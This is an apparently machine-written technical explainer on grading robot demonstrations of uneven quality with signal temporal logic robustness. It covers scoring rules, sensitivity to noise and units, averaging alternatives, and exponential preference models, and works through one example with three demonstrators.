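# Learning from demonstrations of uneven quality with signal temporal logic robustness

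## Demonstrations of uneven quality and the logic used to grade them

Learning from demonstrations is a family of methods by which a robot learns a skill from recorded examples of a task rather than from a hand-written controller. A demonstration is a recorded finite sequence of states, often paired with actions, that a person or a program produces to show how to do the task. The most direct method, behavior cloning, uses these recordings as training data to fit a policy (a rule that maps states to actions) that copies the teacher. Inverse reinforcement learning instead searches for a reward function, a numerical score for states or actions, that would explain the teacher's behavior. The robot then learns to collect that reward, including in situations the teacher never showed.

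Both approaches work best when the teacher performs well, but teachers often do not. A trembling hand or a jittery sensor makes the recorded path noisy. A novice may take a long route, which makes the recording inefficient, or stop before the goal, which leaves it incomplete. Some recordings are unsafe because the robot clips an obstacle. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, observe that giving a safe demonstration is itself a skill, and that a recording cannot explicitly specify its safety conditions. They add that demonstrations can differ even when the teachers are skilled, because a task may have many optimal demonstrations, each serving a different objective. For example, one teacher may drive for speed and another for comfort.

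Telling these cases apart requires a standard that doesn't come from the recordings themselves. Puranic and colleagues describe earlier methods for imperfect demonstrations as filtering out the bad recordings, or classifying them as suboptimal when most of the others are optimal. With three recordings from three people, there may be no such majority. They instead have the user write down at least part of what the task requires in a formal language, signal temporal logic (STL), and score every recording against it. The score, called robustness, is a signed number that measures how far a recording meets or misses a requirement.

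### The logic and its score

Maler and Ničković introduced signal temporal logic (STL) in 2004 by adding numerical predicates to metric temporal logic, a logic of real time, so that engineers could check simulated behavior against written requirements. A signal is any quantity that varies over time, such as a robot's distance to a wall. The smallest formula is a predicate, an inequality of the form $f(x(t)) \ge 0$, where $x(t)$ is the state at time $t$ and $f$ is a real-valued function. For example, "the distance to the obstacle is at least 1 m" becomes $d(t) - 1 \ge 0$, where $d(t)$ is the distance in meters.

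The Boolean operators "not", "and" and "or" combine predicates into larger formulas, and temporal operators specify when in an interval $I$ a formula must hold. "Always", written $G_I$, requires its subformula to hold at every moment of the interval. "Eventually", $F_I$, requires it to hold at at least one moment. The formula $\varphi \, U_I \, \psi$, "φ until ψ", requires ψ to hold at some moment in the interval and φ at every moment before that. Operators can also be nested. In one of Maler and Ničković's examples, a signal $x$ must stay below 6 in absolute value at all times and, whenever a trigger rises, must drop below 1 within 600 time units and remain there for at least 300. Leaving out the trigger condition, the second requirement is written $F_{[0,600]}\,G_{[0,300]}(|x| < 1)$, with "always" nested inside "eventually".

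A formula of this sort is true or false of a given signal, and for physical systems that is rather coarse. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, take the requirement $x \le c$ as their illustration. A plain verdict lumps a value just above $c$ together with one far above it, and a slightly late event together with one that never happens. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, had already worked out a remedy for metric temporal logic, which was to grade a signal by the size of the disturbance it can absorb before the verdict flips. Donzé and Maler restated that measure for STL as a set of rules that build the number from the inside of the formula outwards. With $\rho(\varphi, x, t)$ for the robustness of signal $x$ with respect to formula φ at time $t$, the rules are:

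| Formula | Robustness at time $t$ |
|---|---|
| predicate $f(x) \ge 0$ | $f(x(t))$ |
| not φ | $-\rho(\varphi, x, t)$ |
| φ and ψ | $\min(\rho(\varphi, x, t),\ \rho(\psi, x, t))$ |
| φ or ψ | $\max(\rho(\varphi, x, t),\ \rho(\psi, x, t))$ |
| always, $G_I\,\varphi$ | minimum of $\rho(\varphi, x, t')$ over $t'$ in $t+I$ |
| eventually, $F_I\,\varphi$ | maximum of $\rho(\varphi, x, t')$ over $t'$ in $t+I$ |
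| until, $\varphi\,U_I\,\psi$ | $\max_{t' \in t+I} \min\big(\rho(\psi, x, t'),\ \min_{t'' \in [t,t')} \rho(\varphi, x, t'')\big)$ |

The score of a whole recording is its robustness value at $t = 0$. "And" and "always" return the minimum of the values they combine, while "or" and "eventually" return the maximum. For example, if four samples of a robot's distance from an obstacle are 3.0, 1.9, 1.2 and 2.4 m, the predicate $d \ge 1$ takes the values 2.0, 0.9, 0.2 and 1.4, and "always" returns 0.2. Only the smallest value affects the result, so a single faulty reading can determine it. For each candidate moment $t'$, "φ until ψ" takes the smaller of ψ's value at $t'$ and φ's lowest value up to $t'$, and it returns the largest of these results.

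Minimum and maximum are the original choice, but others are possible. Weighted STL, for instance, attaches positive weights to the operators, which changes the value of the score but never its sign.

A signal satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. Donzé and Maler call this property soundness, and the argument for it follows the table line by line. By definition, a predicate holds when $f$ is at least zero. The minimum of several numbers is positive exactly when all of them are, which is the condition for "and" and "always". The maximum is positive when at least one of them is, which is the condition for "or" and "eventually". Changing the sign swaps satisfaction and violation, as "not" requires.

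A score of exactly zero does not show whether a demonstration satisfies a formula. Fainekos and Pappas point out that a value on the boundary of a permitted set has distance zero from the set whether or not the set includes its boundary. Negating a formula flips the sign of its score, so when a formula scores zero, its negation does too, even though only one of them can be true.

The size of the robustness value also indicates how much disturbance a signal can tolerate, though it does not measure the demonstrator's intentions. Fainekos and Pappas proved that if a signal has robustness $r$, every other signal that stays closer to it than $|r|$ at every moment gets the same verdict. In the example above, any path whose clearance always differs from the recorded one by less than 0.2 m also keeps the required distance. In general, the signal may tolerate a larger disturbance than the computed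 value indicates, but the value is exact for a signal that satisfies a formula made only of predicates, "and" and "always".

### Three demonstrators and two requirements

Puranic and colleagues separate hard requirements from soft ones. A system must obey hard requirements at all times, and these typically have the form "always φ". Soft requirements express performance or efficiency and may compete with one another. For a robot that must keep at least 1 m from an obstacle and arrive at its goal within 20 s, the clearance is hard and the deadline is soft. Staying inside the workspace and keeping joint velocities within their permitted range are also hard requirements. In Puranic and colleagues' grid-world experiments, only avoiding obstacles is hard; even reaching the goal is soft, as is reaching it quickly.

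The deadline needs to be written carefully because the robustness of the obvious formula doesn't reflect how early the robot arrives. In "eventually, within 20 s, the robot is at the goal", the predicate measures distance to the goal, so the robustness is in meters and measures how deep into the goal region the robot gets. Donzé and Maler show the same limitation with three signals that reach an equal peak within a time window. One is positive for much of the window, one has a short spike, and one almost misses the window's end, yet all three have the same robustness. They define a separate measure, time robustness, for how far events can shift in time before the formula's truth value changes.

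A simpler method is enough for this example. We can record the elapsed time $\tau$ as another signal, end each recording when the robot arrives, and require $G(\tau \le 20)$. The smallest value of $20 - \tau$ then falls on the last sample, so the margin is the number of seconds to spare. The requirement must use "always" ($G$). Puranic and colleagues write their speed requirement with "eventually", as $F_{[0,T]}(t \le T_{goal})$. Under a literal reading, every recording satisfies that formula at its first sample, when $t = 0$, however late the robot arrives.

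Three people now demonstrate the task:

| Demonstrator | Closest approach | Arrival | Clearance margin | Time margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 m | 12 s | 0.2 m | 8 s |
| B | 2 m | 14 s | 1 m | 6 s |
| C | 4 m | 18.5 s | 3 m | 1.5 s |

All three demonstrators satisfy both requirements, so a true-or-false verdict cannot rank them. Their clearance margins rank them C, B, A, and their time margins reverse that order. Joining the requirements with "and" gives each person a single score, the smaller of the two margins (0.2 for A, 1 for B and 1.5 for C). But this minimum compares meters with seconds, and switching to centimeters would put A first. Ranking the demonstrators therefore requires a separate judgment about how to trade clearance against time.

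### Grading by a formula, or inferring one

One way to use these scores is to take the formula and its thresholds as given and question the demonstrations, as Puranic and colleagues do. The user supplies the formulas, and the algorithm computes the robustness of every recording for every formula. These values determine how much each recording contributes to the robot's reward. In an example on a six-by-six grid, one path reaches its goal within nine steps but passes through forbidden cells. On a forbidden cell, the distance to the nearest forbidden cell is 0, but the formula requires at least 1, so the margin is −1 even though the path reaches its goal.

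The other use starts from trusted recordings and treats part of the formula as unknown. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the general task as specification mining, the automatic generation of formal requirements from past experience or informal descriptions. The unknown part may be a threshold, a time limit, the weights in weighted STL, or the whole structure of the formula.

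Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026), in *Video2STL*, divide this work between two sources of evidence, a video of the task and successful runs of the target robot. A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, turns the video into formulas with blanks in them. For a robot that pushes a cube, one formula requires that the cube at some point move toward the goal and be at the goal within a further time $h$, where $h$ is a blank. Atasever and colleagues fill in the blanks by fitting thresholds and time limits on 70% of the successful runs, and use the other 30% to discard formulas that successful behavior does not support.

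Margins mean less when the thresholds come from the data. Suppose nobody had stated the limits of 1 m and 20 s, and a learner chose the strictest limits that A, B and C all meet. The worst demonstration on each requirement would then set the zero point for the others. The limits would be 1.2 m, the closest approach, and 18.5 s, the time of the slowest run. A's clearance margin would drop from 0.2 m to zero and C's time margin from 1.5 s to zero, although nobody had driven differently.

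A demonstration's cost can also help identify the task formula. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020) infers formulas in linear temporal logic, which is related to STL but uses true-or-false propositions, and narrows down the candidates partly by generating lower-cost trajectories. If a lower-cost path would also have satisfied a candidate formula, a reasonably efficient demonstrator would have taken it, so the candidate probably leaves out a requirement. By that reasoning, C takes 6.5 s longer than A for a reason, perhaps to stay well clear of the obstacle. The inference depends on the assumption that demonstrators are reasonably efficient, and the paper leaves mislabeled demonstrations to future work.

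There is little experimental evidence yet on how these methods would perform with ordinary people and real robots. Manganaris and colleagues find that most studies combining inverse reinforcement learning with formal requirements have tested policies only in very simple discrete or classic control environments, though the most recent ones cover two-dimensional navigation, simulated locomotion and driving.

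C is the awkward case for both uses. C may have kept 4 m away where 1 m would do because C values clearance more than A does, and then a learner should take the difference into account. C may also have swung wide for lack of skill, or exaggerated on purpose so that the robot would notice the obstacle. The requirement can't be used to tell these explanations apart. It is a hard requirement, so 1 m already makes the behavior acceptable, and the extra 3 m add only tolerance to disturbance under the requirement. A method that prefers C's recording to A's for its clearance therefore adds the assumption that people exceed a requirement by more when they care about it more.

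## How noise, units and the choice of formula change a robustness score

So far, the margins of A, B and C have been exact numbers in meters and seconds, combined by taking their minimum. But real recordings contain noise, the units are a choice, and researchers have proposed several alternatives to the minimum. The noise, the units and the formula can each change how the three demonstrators rank, even when their motions stay the same.

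### One moment decides the score

Suppose the four distances from the earlier example, 3.0, 1.9, 1.2 and 2.4 m, come from A's run, which scores 0.2 m. A robot that stays 1.2 m from the obstacle throughout its run also scores 0.2 m, even though A came that close only once. The scores would still be equal if A had been 10 m away at the other three points.

Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, found such ties while planning paths for automated vehicles. They drew 21 paths by hand for a car overtaking a broken-down vehicle and scored each path on staying in the lane. At a moment when the car was already outside the lane, the eleven paths that steered back toward the lane all had the same robustness because the car's worst deviation was the same on each. Returning sooner did not raise the score.

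The tie also affects learning. When several requirements are joined with "and", improving any requirement but the worst does not change the score, which *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) calls the shadowing problem. A novice who fixes three out of four faults gets the same score as before if the fourth was the most serious.

The worst moment of a run is a sensible summary of a hard safety requirement, because one collision is enough to ruin the run. It is a poor summary of comfort or smoothness, where most people would care about the whole ride.

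### Noise and the length of a recording

The minimum also tends to select the sample with the most unfavorable measurement error. Suppose A drives past a long obstacle at a steady 1.2 m, and the sensor adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.1 m to every reading. A's true margin is 0.2 m throughout, and a single reading has only a 2.3% chance of falling below 1 m. Over a whole recording the chances add up:

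| Samples | Expected minimum, relative to the true value | A's expected score | Chance of an apparent violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.5σ | 0.05 m | 21% |
| 100 | −2.5σ | −0.05 m | 90% |
| 1,000 | −3.2σ | −0.12 m | almost 100% |

With 100 samples, nine recordings in ten appear to violate a requirement that A met at every moment. If B and C also hold a steady distance, their scores drop by the same 0.25 m on average, but their margins of 1 m and 3 m are larger than that loss. The bias therefore does most harm to demonstrators who satisfy a requirement narrowly.

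The score also depends on the number of samples. If the same drive were recorded with 1,000 samples instead of 100, its score would be about 0.07 m lower on average, so a faster sensor alone can lower a person's score. These figures are upper estimates for most real recordings, because errors in neighboring readings are often correlated, which leaves fewer independent chances for a bad reading. A robot that is close to the obstacle only briefly also has few samples near the minimum.

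"Eventually" errs in the other direction because a maximum selects the reading with the most favorable noise. If the goal region extends 0.5 m from a target and a robot waits 0.6 m away, the true margin is −0.1 m, but the best of 100 readings averages +0.15 m, so the robot seems to have arrived. Long recordings therefore tend to score too low on "always" and too high on "eventually", which is a problem when the careful demonstrators are also the slow ones.

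A robustness score alone can't show whether the shaking in a demonstration came from the demonstrator's hand or from sensor noise. A lower score is correct if the hand trembled, because the robot really did come closer to the obstacle, but wrong if the sensor jittered. Replacing each reading with the median of its neighbors before scoring removes isolated errors, though it may also erase a real, brief approach.

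Averaging the scores of several recordings can also hide violations. Scores of 5, −0.5 and −0.5, for example, average 1.3 despite two violations. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) use reinforcement learning to train controllers that maximize the probability of satisfying the requirement. They don't maximize expected robustness, because a few very high scores could then outweigh frequent violations. They treat each predicate as true with some probability under an assumed random disturbance. With the Gaussian noise above, a clearance of 1.2 m would have a 98% probability of meeting the 1 m limit.

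### Units and scaling

Since the combined score compares a distance with a time, a suitable choice of units can put any of the three demonstrators first:

| Units | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| meters and seconds | 0.2 | 1 | 1.5 | C |
| feet and seconds | 0.66 | 3.28 | 1.5 | B |
| centimeters and seconds | 8 | 6 | 1.5 | A |

In centimeters the clearance margins are 20, 100 and 300, so every driver's time margin is the smaller number and the fastest driver ranks first. The choice of units sets how many seconds a meter of clearance counts for. If it counts for less than 1.5 seconds, C ranks first; between 1.5 and 30 seconds, B does; and above 30 seconds, A does. The signs never change, so the units affect the ranking but not whether each driver meets the requirements.

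In *Logic of Fuzzy Paths*, Grover, Gupta and Křetínský (2026) give an example with distance to a wall in millimeters and temperature in degrees, where a score of −20 could mean either that a robot is 2 cm too close to the wall or that a room is dangerously cold. Rescaling would help, but they note that it requires knowledge of the domain.

Known bounds are one source of scales. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, rescale every signal to run from −1 to 1 and take half its distance from the threshold, which amounts to dividing the margin by the signal's full range. If the distance sensor reads from 0 to 10 m and recordings last at most 40 s, the margins become:

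| Demonstrator | Clearance | Time | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.0375 | 0.0375 |

B now comes first. But with a sensor that reads up to 50 m, the clearance margins shrink to a fifth of their size and C comes first. Scaling by bounds assumes that the full range of every signal matters equally, but a sensor's range has little to do with what a demonstrator cares about.

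A piecewise-linear function gives the designer more control. The clearance score could rise from 0 to 1 over the first meter of margin and stay at 1 beyond it, and the time score could do the same over the first 10 seconds. The combined scores are then 0.2 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.15 for C. To set these limits, someone has to know where extra margin stops being useful. The flat part also caps the reward for exaggeration, which matters when scores are used as evidence of intent.

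The hyperbolic tangent $\tanh(\rho/c)$ gives a smooth version of the same shape. It is nearly proportional to the margin ρ when ρ is small compared with $c$, and levels off at 1 as ρ grows. It solves the problem of units only if each requirement has its own $c$. Applying the same tanh to all the raw margins doesn't change the ranking of demonstrations by their minimum margin, because tanh is an increasing function and preserves the order of the margins.

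All three methods preserve the sign as long as zero maps to zero, but none adapts to the surroundings. A single scale for deviations doesn't work in the corridor Grover and colleagues describe, where a 40 cm deviation from the usual path is normal in the wide part but close to a collision in the narrow part.

### Smoothing and averaging

The other way to change the score is to replace the minimum and maximum. Below, $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_m$ are the values that "and" or "always" combines.

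Smooth approximations came from a practical need, since the minimum has no derivative where two values tie and this hampers optimization. A common substitute is

$$-\frac{1}{k}\ln\sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{-k\rho_i},$$

and for the maximum, the same expression with both minus signs removed. The larger $k$ is, the closer the result comes to the true minimum. The error can reach $\ln(m)/k$, so it grows with the number of samples. With $k = 10$ and 100 noise-free samples at A's steady margin of 0.2 m, the smooth minimum is −0.26 m, although A satisfies the requirement. The smooth maximum errs upward, so a robot that waits 0.1 m short of its goal for 100 samples gets +0.36 m.

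Averaging uses all the values. The plain average isn't sound, because good moments can outweigh a violation. Mehdipour and colleagues avoid this with two separate rules. When every value is positive, their arithmetic-geometric mean (AGM) robustness is

$$\sqrt[m]{(1+\rho_1)(1+\rho_2)\cdots(1+\rho_m)}\;-\;1.$$

If any value is zero or negative, the score is instead the sum of the negative values divided by $m$, so positive values can't cancel a violation. "Or" and "eventually" follow the same rules with the signs reversed. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019), by the same group, extends the idea to continuous-time signals by replacing the sums and products with integrals.

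AGM robustness separates some signals that the standard score treats as equal. Mehdipour and colleagues give three signals that reach the same margin of 0.5 under "eventually" but hold it for different lengths of time. Their AGM scores are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. However, AGM also changes the meaning of the formula. "Eventually reach the goal" becomes closer to "reach the goal and stay there as long as possible", which a demonstrator who only had to touch the goal may not have intended.

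According to Halder and colleagues, Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta later showed that many such scores are special cases of a generalized mean. In the version Halder and colleagues use, positive values combine as $\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum \rho_i^{p}\right)^{1/p}$. If there is a violation, the score is the negative of the same kind of mean, taken over the sizes of the violations, with satisfied parts counted as zero. A higher exponent $p$ gives more weight to the largest margins or violations.

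Varnai and Dimarogonas designed a score that stays nearer to the minimum. For positive values it is a weighted average,

$$\frac{w_1\rho_1+\cdots+w_m\rho_m}{w_1+\cdots+w_m}, \qquad w_i = \exp\!\big(\nu\,(1-\rho_i/\rho_{\min})\big),$$

where $\rho_{\min}$ is the smallest value and the parameter ν controls how fast the weights fall as values rise above it. A related formula keeps the result negative when $\rho_{\min}$ is negative.

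The table applies each score to the example. The first three columns of numbers give clearance scores in meters for the steady run at 1.2 m, for A's four samples, and for the same samples with one 1.2 m reading wrongly recorded as 0.8 m. The last column ranks the demonstrators on both requirements, using margins scaled by the 10 m and 40 s ranges.

| Score | Steady 1.2 m | A's run | A's run, one faulty reading | Ranking |
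|---|---|---|---|---|
| minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.20 | B, C, A |
| smooth minimum, $k=10$ | 0.06 | 0.20 | −0.20 | B, C, A |
| plain average | 0.20 | 1.13 | 1.03 | C, B, A |
| AGM | 0.20 | 1.01 | −0.05 | C, B, A |
| generalized mean, exponent 2 | 0.20 | 1.30 | −0.10 | C, A, B |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas, $\nu=3$ | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.20 | B, C, A |

The averaging scores all put C first because an average, unlike the minimum, lets C's 3 m of spare clearance make up for its small time margin. Averaging therefore breaks ties between different trajectories, but it also gives an exaggerated margin more influence on the score. Weights on the operators could offset that influence if someone knows or can learn the right ones.

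Averaging also obscures the size of a violation. In an example from Halder and colleagues, two requirements have margins of −100 and 0.1, and their generalized mean with exponent 1 is about −50, which understates the violation by half.

Time robustness, which Donzé and Maler introduced alongside the standard score, changes the predicate values but still combines them with the minimum and maximum. Each predicate's value is the length of time it has held its current truth value, or will continue to hold it, with a plus sign for true and a minus sign for false. For example, if the formula is "eventually, within 20 s, the robot is at the goal" and each robot stays at the goal after arriving, looking back from the 20-second mark gives 8 s for A, 6 s for B and 1.5 s for C. These match the time margins found earlier but don't require a separate clock signal. Time robustness ignores distance, so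 a near miss and a wide one can get the same score. In a simulated intersection, Halder and colleagues found that a planner using a version that measures time both backward and forward drove the car off the road and never brought it back.

Halder and colleagues prefer to add the time and distance margins inside each predicate and keep the outer minimum unchanged. Their combined score distinguished the overtaking paths that the standard score could not, but it needs a weight for time against distance, so the user must again decide how much distance a given amount of time is worth.

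### Soundness and the single bad sample

AGM robustness reduces the effect of the faulty reading from −0.20 to −0.05 m, and with 100 samples the effect would be only −0.002 m. The score still turns negative, as any sound score must, because one recorded sample below 1 m violates "always at least 1 m". For A's steady drive with 100 noisy samples, AGM robustness would therefore be negative nine times in ten, just as the minimum is, but the violation would average about a millimeter. This helps a learner that uses the size of the score, but not one that discards every recording with a negative score. To correct the sign, a designer has to clean the signal or relax the formula, for example by allowing a short violation.

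A smooth score can still be sound. Halder and colleagues separate the guarantee that a nonnegative score means satisfaction from the guarantee that a negative score means violation. They pair the smooth minimum above with a different smooth maximum that never exceeds the true one, which preserves the first guarantee but not the second. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a smooth score that is positive exactly when the formula holds. AGM, the generalized mean, and the score of Varnai and Dimarogonas also have the correct sign away from zero.

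Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that no rule for scoring "and" can be sound, smooth everywhere and idempotent (equal margins combine to that same margin) at once. When one of two margins is zero and the other is positive, soundness and continuity force the combined score to be zero. The score is therefore flat along both axes at the point where both margins are zero. If it is also smooth there, it hardly rises when both margins grow by the same small amount, but idempotence requires it to rise by exactly that amount.

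AGM gives up continuity. If A's lowest reading sinks gradually through 1 m while the others stay the same, the AGM score drops from 0.92 m to zero at once. Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect that such jumps hurt learning, and their simulation is consistent with this. A robot with limited speed had to keep visiting two nearby regions, each at least once every four seconds. One of two plausible solutions was too fast for it. They ran the learning algorithm 25 times for each score, with no guidance, weak guidance or strong guidance toward the right solution, and counted the runs that ended in a feasible one:

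| Score | No guidance | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| AGM | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Their score reached satisfaction 20–25% faster than the minimum, but without guidance the minimum found the right solution more often. They attribute AGM's poor results to the jumps and to the large reward it gives for raising one margin far above the rest.

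Mehdipour and colleagues tested resistance to disturbance by planning a robot's visits to two regions and then adding Gaussian noise to its controls. The plan that maximized AGM robustness failed in 41% of simulations, compared with 58% for the plan that maximized the smooth approximation. The AGM plan kept the robot in each region for two or three time steps, while the other plan kept it there for only one. *Automated Testing with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotic Controllers* (2021) adopts AGM because a score for testing should reflect both space and time.

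These comparisons all concern how well a score guides a robot's own search, rather than how well it grades people. *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (2021) likewise evaluates scores by soundness, smoothness and whether gradient-based optimization is guaranteed to reach a local maximum. Smoothness and guaranteed convergence matter little for ranking finished recordings.

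A score used for ranking must never fall when one margin improves and the others stay the same. The minimum and AGM meet this condition, but Varnai and Dimarogonas's score doesn't. With $\nu = 3$, it gives −0.92 to a recording with margins of −1 and −0.6, and −1.00 to a recording with margins of −1 and 2. The second recording ranks lower even though it is equally bad on one requirement and much better on the other.

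## Turning a robustness score into a probability

A scoring rule does not settle how much a learner should conclude from the scores. If C clears the obstacle by 3 m and A by 0.2 m, something still has to turn that gap into evidence. The usual choice in inverse reinforcement learning is an exponential. Applied to robustness, it gives a trajectory ξ the probability

$$P(\xi \mid \varphi, \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\rho(\varphi,\xi)}}{Z(\varphi,\beta)}, \qquad Z(\varphi,\beta) = \sum_{\xi'} e^{\beta\,\rho(\varphi,\xi')}.$$

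Here $\rho(\varphi,\xi)$ is the robustness of the whole trajectory, and the rationality coefficient β sets how strongly the demonstrator favors higher scores. The normalizing constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It is the sum of $e^{\beta\rho(\varphi,\xi)}$ over every trajectory the demonstrator could have produced, or an integral if the space is continuous. Each extra meter of margin multiplies a trajectory's probability by $e^{\beta}$. With β = 1 per meter, C's path is about 16 times as probable as A's.

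### Where the exponential comes from

One way to derive the formula above is to suppose that a person tries to pick the highest-scoring path but misjudges each path's score by a random error. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer upper tail, then the formula gives exactly the chance of picking a given path, with a larger β when the errors are smaller.

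The other derivation uses maximum entropy. As the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, infinitely many reward functions could account for the same behavior. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning therefore looks for a distribution that matches the expert's average features and is otherwise as spread out as possible. With robustness as the only feature and $\bar r$ as the demonstrators' average score, the task is to maximize $-\sum p\ln p$ subject to $\sum p = 1$ and $\sum p\,\rho = \bar r$. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

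$$-\ln p(\xi) - 1 + \lambda + \beta\,\rho(\xi) = 0,$$

so $p(\xi)$ is proportional to $e^{\beta\rho(\xi)}$. The multiplier on the average score is β, and λ supplies the normalizing constant. Maximum likelihood leads to the same β. The derivative of the average log-likelihood with respect to β is $\bar r$ minus the model's own average score, which is zero when the two averages agree.

Both derivations assume that the demonstrator was pursuing robustness. If people care about the first meter of spare clearance and hardly at all about the third, the same arguments give an exponential of a function that flattens as the margin grows. The idea that every extra meter is equally strong evidence therefore comes from the choice of score, not from the derivations.

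### What β says about skill

When β = 0, every trajectory is equally probable, and as β grows, the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring ones. The value of β depends on what else the demonstrator could have done, so β alone does not measure skill.

Suppose the obstacle stands in a hall where a path's closest approach can be anything from 0 to 5 m, and every distance is equally available. A, B and C came within 1.2, 2 and 4 m, an average of 2.4 m. Someone choosing at random would average 2.5 m, so the best-fitting β is slightly negative. The same three recordings give quite different values in other halls:

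| Widest possible clearance | Random average | Fitted β (per meter) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 2 m | 0.31 |
| 5 m | 2.5 m | −0.05 |
| 10 m | 5 m | −0.38 |

The representation of a path matters even more. Suppose a path consists of 100 distance readings, each of which can independently take any value from 0 to 5 m. Nearly every random path then comes very close to the obstacle at some point, and the fitted β rises to about 38. Real robots can't move so erratically, so the reference set should contain only physically possible trajectories. If the environment is random, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* also includes the environment's dynamics in the distribution.

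β has units too. A value of 1 per meter is 0.01 per centimeter, so "β = 1" means nothing until the margin has a unit. And a low value need not mean a lack of skill. Sensor noise also lowers the fitted β, and so does a person like A who was in a hurry and had no wish for extra clearance. At most, β measures skill at the task that the formula describes.

### Likelihoods, weights and comparisons

The exponential can serve three purposes, and the normalizing constant plays a different part in each.

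A likelihood holds the recordings fixed and compares hypotheses about the demonstrator, such as different formulas or different values of β. For the three recordings, the log-likelihood is

$$\beta(\rho_A + \rho_B + \rho_C) - 3\ln Z(\varphi,\beta).$$

Each demonstration counts as one observation, and its robustness score is simply added to a sum. The normalizer $Z$ has to stay in the formula because it changes with the hypothesis.

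A weight on demonstrations works the other way round. The formula is fixed, and the learner decides how much to copy from each recording. Exponential weights divide $e^{\beta\rho}$ by the sum over the recordings at hand. For the clearance margins 0.2, 1 and 3 m with β = 1, the exponentials are 1.22, 2.72 and 20.09, which add up to 24.03:

| Weighting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| satisfaction only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
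| β = 0.1 | 29% | 32% | 39% |
| β = 1 | 5% | 11% | 84% |
| β = 3 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 99.7% |

All three people met the requirement, yet at β = 1 the learner gives five-sixths of the total weight to C's demonstration. These shares would be the model's probabilities only if the three paths were the only possible ones. They also depend on who else took part, so adding a fourth person with a margin of 4 m would give that person 69% of the weight and leave C with 26%.

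The exponential weights also have no step at zero robustness. A path that misses the requirement by 0.1 m gets 82% of the weight of a path that meets it with 0.1 m to spare. This is clearly wrong for a hard requirement, so a designer who wants exponential weights has to use a separate rule to remove the violating recordings, or the violating parts of them.

A comparison needs only two trajectories. If someone chooses between $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$, the exponential model gives

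$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \frac{e^{\beta\rho_1}}{e^{\beta\rho_1}+e^{\beta\rho_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\rho_1-\rho_2)}},$$

which is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise preferences. $Z$ appears in the probability of both trajectories, so it cancels. With β = 1 and clearance as the only requirement, the model expects people to choose C over A 94% of the time, C over B 88% and B over A 69%.

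The drawback of removing $Z$ is that somebody has to make the comparisons. Three separate recordings contain no comparisons, since A never said that 1.2 m was better than 4 m. Software could generate comparisons from the robustness scores, but these would add no information about people.

Large margins also make this model fragile. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) shows that a Bradley–Terry prediction for one pair becomes very sensitive to the probabilities of related pairs when those probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Suppose people choose path 1 over path 2 with probability 0.99, and path 2 over path 3 with probability 0.01. The model then predicts that they will choose path 1 over path 3 with probability 0.5. If the first probability is 0.999 instead of 0.99, the prediction rises to 0.91. At β = 1, a robustness difference of 4.6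 m is enough to produce a probability of 0.99. Distinguishing 0.99 from 0.999 takes hundreds of answers.

### What the published STL methods do

Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, cite earlier work as showing that performance variations in trajectories "obey an exponential form", but they apply the exponential to the requirements' priority weights, not to trajectory performance. A softmax divides each weight's exponential by the sum of all the exponentials, so the resulting shares add up to one. Weights of 2 and 1 become shares of 73% and 27%. A demonstration's score is the sum of its margins, each multiplied by its requirement's share, so doubling a margin only doubles its contribution. Their 2021 method also applies the softmax to the weights. Neither paper defines a probability over trajectories, and neither method produces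 the 84% shown for C in the table above.

In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) propose an unnormalized score for learning from demonstrations. They choose the weights of a weighted STL formula to maximize the sum of the demonstrations' weighted robustness. If every demonstration satisfies the formula, raising a weight never lowers this sum, so setting all the weights to their upper limit is always optimal, however the demonstrations differ. The regularization term that the paper allows, or constraints from other data, could change this. The paper's two experiments don't have this problem because they use preferences and rankings, for which the objective counts correctly ordered pairs.

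A normalized likelihood does appear in work on learning from comparisons. Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*, put weighted robustness inside the Bradley–Terry formula. They sample a finite set of candidate weights, give each equal probability, and update the probabilities by Bayes' rule after every answer. The magnitude of the weights then affects how decisive a person's modeled choices are, which overlaps with the effect of β.

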